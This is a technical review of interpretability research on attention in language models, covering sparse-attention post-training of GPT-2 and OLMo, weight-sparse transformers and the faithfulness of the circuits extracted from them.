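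SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all require each unit to write in a single direction, so they split any behaviour that copies many kinds of information into several units. Lorsa produced separate induction units for "you", last names and abbreviations, although a person would probably describe them as one behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow and broad behaviours by grouping features that used the same heads. They found a continuous range of group sizes, with no obvious point at which to stop splitting.

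Parameter decomposition has a different form of the same problem. Every piece is rank-1, so a complex behaviour needs many pieces. For the closing bracket, the third attention layer alone used 2 query, 4 key, 9 value and 14 output pieces. The Goodfire researchers have a method for grouping pieces into larger components, but they rarely used it.

A unit with many dimensions can still have a short description. Induction can copy almost any word, but its rule is simply to find the last place the current token appeared and copy the token that came after it. Researchers don't yet have a similarly short description of the answer-selection head. If that head is a single unit, splitting the layer correctly would only return the same head, and researchers would still have to work out what it does.

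## Models trained to attend to fewer tokens

Researchers can also change a model so that there is less attention to explain. One method retrains an existing model to use only a few of the links between tokens, where a link is a head at one position drawing on another position. A second method trains a new model in which nearly all the parameters are zero. Both produce much smaller circuits. But a retrained model may work differently from the original, and removing most links does not explain why a head still uses the rest.

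### Closing links while holding the loss fixed

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a toy example in which two small transformers learned to add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary one spread information about each digit over all the positions. The other was trained with a penalty on attention links between tokens, and it learned a method that a person would recognise. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits being summed to produce it. In the second, it attended to the carry when there was one.

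To get a similar effect in a language model that someone has already trained, the researchers add a gate to every link. Softmax alone can't close a link, because it gives every available position at least a tiny weight. For current position i and earlier position j, the gate is open with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The head then writes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

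where gᵢⱼ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, aᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight and vⱼ is the value vector (leaving out the output matrix).

Suppose a head's query vector has 64 entries, and its dot products with the keys of two earlier tokens are 4 and −4. Dividing by √64 gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The gates are open with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so the head will usually write 0.73 times the first value vector and nothing from the second token, whose weight of 0.27 is not reassigned to the first.

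A head can therefore close all its links and write nothing. This should make attention sinks less necessary, as with the output gates described earlier. In the retrained GPT-2, heads attended to the first token mainly in the first three layers, and this attention was close to zero from layer 5 onward.

Training minimises

expected number of open links + λ (loss − τ)

The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, measures prediction error. The target τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. While the loss is above τ, λ grows and training focuses on improving predictions; when it falls below τ, λ shrinks and training closes more links. The researchers also trained the model to match the original model's predictions, which made training more stable.

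### What the retrained models kept

| Model | Parameters | Length of training texts | Loss before | Loss after | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

On a text of 64 tokens, 0.22 per cent is fewer than ten links per head. Draye and colleagues' claim that the method makes attention sparse without sacrificing performance is nearly true. The higher losses correspond to perplexity increases of about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 5 per cent for OLMo, and the sparse OLMo stayed close to the original on a range of standard tests. Retraining took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, each on a single graphics processor.

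Because the training texts were short, it is unclear whether the method would harm a model's use of long prompts. In a preliminary check, Draye and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 1B with a context window of 8,192 tokens and kept about 0.4 per cent of its links. The retrained model found a planted fact 91.9 per cent of the time and a planted passkey 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 and 92.5 per cent for a version with ordinary attention. But a model can retrieve one planted item through very few links, so tasks that combine information from many positions would be a harder test. The researchers leave those tasks for later work.

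### Smaller circuits

To find a circuit, the researchers used patching on pairs of prompts with different correct answers. They ranked components by how much swapping each one's activation lowered the model's preference for the correct answer. They then counted how many of the top components they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of that preference.

Continuing a repeated string of letters took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. The 9 heads also had cleaner induction patterns, in which each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance. The other tasks included two versions of the indirect-object task, one for each model, with longer sentences for OLMo. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

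Training had closed more than 99 per cent of the links, and a closed link can't be part of a circuit, which makes the reduction in links less surprising. The number of heads, which is better evidence of whether the computation became simpler, fell much less.

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. In an ordinary model, dozens of heads may carry a single edge, which is the influence of one feature on another. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on the ordinary and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten graphs. On average, they needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of an edge in the sparse model, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of a query position and a key position. Computing these contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed links contribute exactly zero. They lacked the resources to train such transcoders for OLMo,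 so their evidence about features comes only from GPT-2.

### The opposite of "large"

The sparse GPT-2 completes the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "` with "small". In its attribution graph, features for size at the word "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads in the later layers carry 80 per cent of this influence, working in parallel from "large" to the last token. In the original GPT-2, it takes more than forty heads to carry the same share.

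Draye and colleagues then looked for the features that affected the queries and keys of these five heads. The queries depended mainly on features for text in quotation marks, active at the last token. The keys depended on features for "large" and "opposite". (A table in the paper swaps the queries and keys, but the text fits the token positions better.) So the heads seem to select a word to put in the quotation marks, and to attend to "large" because it is marked as the word whose opposite is needed. Their OV circuits then turn "large" into "small".

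Kamath and colleagues had used QK attribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a similar prompt, a request in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Haiku answered "grand". A limited set of heads again carried the change from small to large, but the features were arranged differently.

| | Sparse GPT-2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Query side | Text in quotation marks | "Opposite" |
| Key side | "Large" and "opposite" | Adjectives |
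| Evidence | Attribution | Attribution and intervention |

When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. Draye and colleagues do not report a similar intervention on the features they found.

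The paper describes its results as agreeing with those from Haiku. Both models do use a small number of heads, but they seem to combine the request and the adjective in different places. In the sparse GPT-2, earlier heads must have carried information about "opposite" to the word "large", where it became part of the key. In Haiku, that information reached the attending position and became part of the query. The models differ in size, training and the language of the prompt, so these two cases can't show whether sparse training caused the difference. A list of the features behind the forty heads in the original GPT-2 would be more informative, but the paper says only that this circuit is much more complicated.

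### Few parameters instead of few links

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed parameters instead of links between tokens. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero, leaving about 1 parameter in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A head in such a model can still attend to every token. But each entry of its queries and keys depends on only a few numbers in the residual stream, so far fewer numbers determine its attention scores.

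Researchers at OpenAI trained these models from scratch on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and other individual activations that could do the task while all the others were fixed at their average values. At the same accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well.

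In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron for its key and the second for its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the score is

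score = constant × quote detector

The head attends to the opening mark because the detector is active there, and it copies the mark's type. This fully explains why the score was high, since the score comes from one product, where an ordinary model's might be the sum of thousands.

In a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, positions compete for attention. One head attends equally to every token and so computes the average of an "open bracket" signal over the text. This average measures how deeply the list is nested, and a later head uses it as its query. If the average is large enough, ordinary tokens score higher than an attention sink, and the later head writes a signal for two closing brackets. Otherwise the sink receives nearly all the attention weight and the later head writes almost nothing.

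This explanation predicts two mistakes. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should fail on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice. Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

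Some parts of even these models are still complex. The parts used for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the string-closing circuit uses, while the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283. The researchers hand-picked the circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single parameters without starting from a circuit and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

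The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

### A circuit without the attention pattern

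A small circuit can give the right answers and still misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the experiments with simple English sentences. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases, but some of the circuits worked differently from the full models.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for this task contained no queries or keys for that head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still succeeded because the values the head copied were large only at names. Someone who studied only this circuit would conclude that the head does not need to find the name, although the head does find it in the full model.

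The search could also find circuits for tasks that make no sense. When the task was to predict "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, about 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95 per cent right, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. In another test, many circuits gave the wrong pronoun when two people in a sentence had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time.

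The post's circuits may be less faithful than OpenAI's because its author set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. This made the circuits smaller, but the author later doubted the choice. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. The post's author blames the search method, not weight-sparse training. Still, a circuit's size and accuracy can't show that it explains attention correctly.

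### Whether the explanation applies to the original model

Even a faithful explanation of a sparse model may not apply to the original model. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed with retrained models that similar predictions are weak evidence of similar mechanisms.

Draye and colleagues found that the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 shared 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, but they give no chance level for this figure. They also compared the open links of each sparse head with the same number of strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only 5 to 10 per cent were the same, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Attention sinks may partly explain the low overlap between links, because many of an original head's strongest links go to the first token, and the sparse model hardly uses such links.

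They reply that they never meant to preserve the original circuit. They think ordinary models spread a behaviour over more heads than necessary, and that retraining reorganises it into something simpler. This answers the objection only for someone willing to replace the original model with the sparse one. That might be reasonable for OLMo, given the small loss in performance. But someone who wants to know why the original OLMo attended to a certain word can treat the sparse model's explanation only as a hypothesis to test.

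To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model at every layer, and back again. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the ordinary model responds to the same information, but not that its heads find the opening mark in the same way. Both models had only four layers.

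### Why the remaining links stay open

Training penalizes every open link, so a link that stays open probably helps the model predict text. This makes a visible link more likely to matter to the output, which is often doubtful in an ordinary attention plot. The penalty helps explain why training kept such links in general, but not why a head opened a particular link on a particular prompt.

On a single prompt, the gate depends on the same dot product of query and key as the attention score, so researchers still have to find the features that made the product large, as Draye and colleagues did for "large" and the closing quotation. They have fewer products to explain, but each may involve as many features as before.

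The gates add something to explain because, unlike softmax weights, they change when something raises all of a query's scores equally. In the example with dot products of 4 and −4, adding 8 to both would leave the attention weights at 0.73 and 0.27 but open the second gate. Closed links also still affect the softmax. Without that increase, the head doesn't draw on the second token, but the token still reduces the first token's weight from 1 to 0.73. A plot showing only open links would hide this effect.

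Weight-sparse models come closer to explaining why a model attends to particular tokens because they simplify how the attention score is computed, as in the string-closing circuit. Draye and colleagues suggest combining weight sparsity with training models to attend to fewer tokens. In principle, that would leave few attention links to explain and few components contributing to each score, but the compute required for weight-sparse training would still limit the approach to small models.
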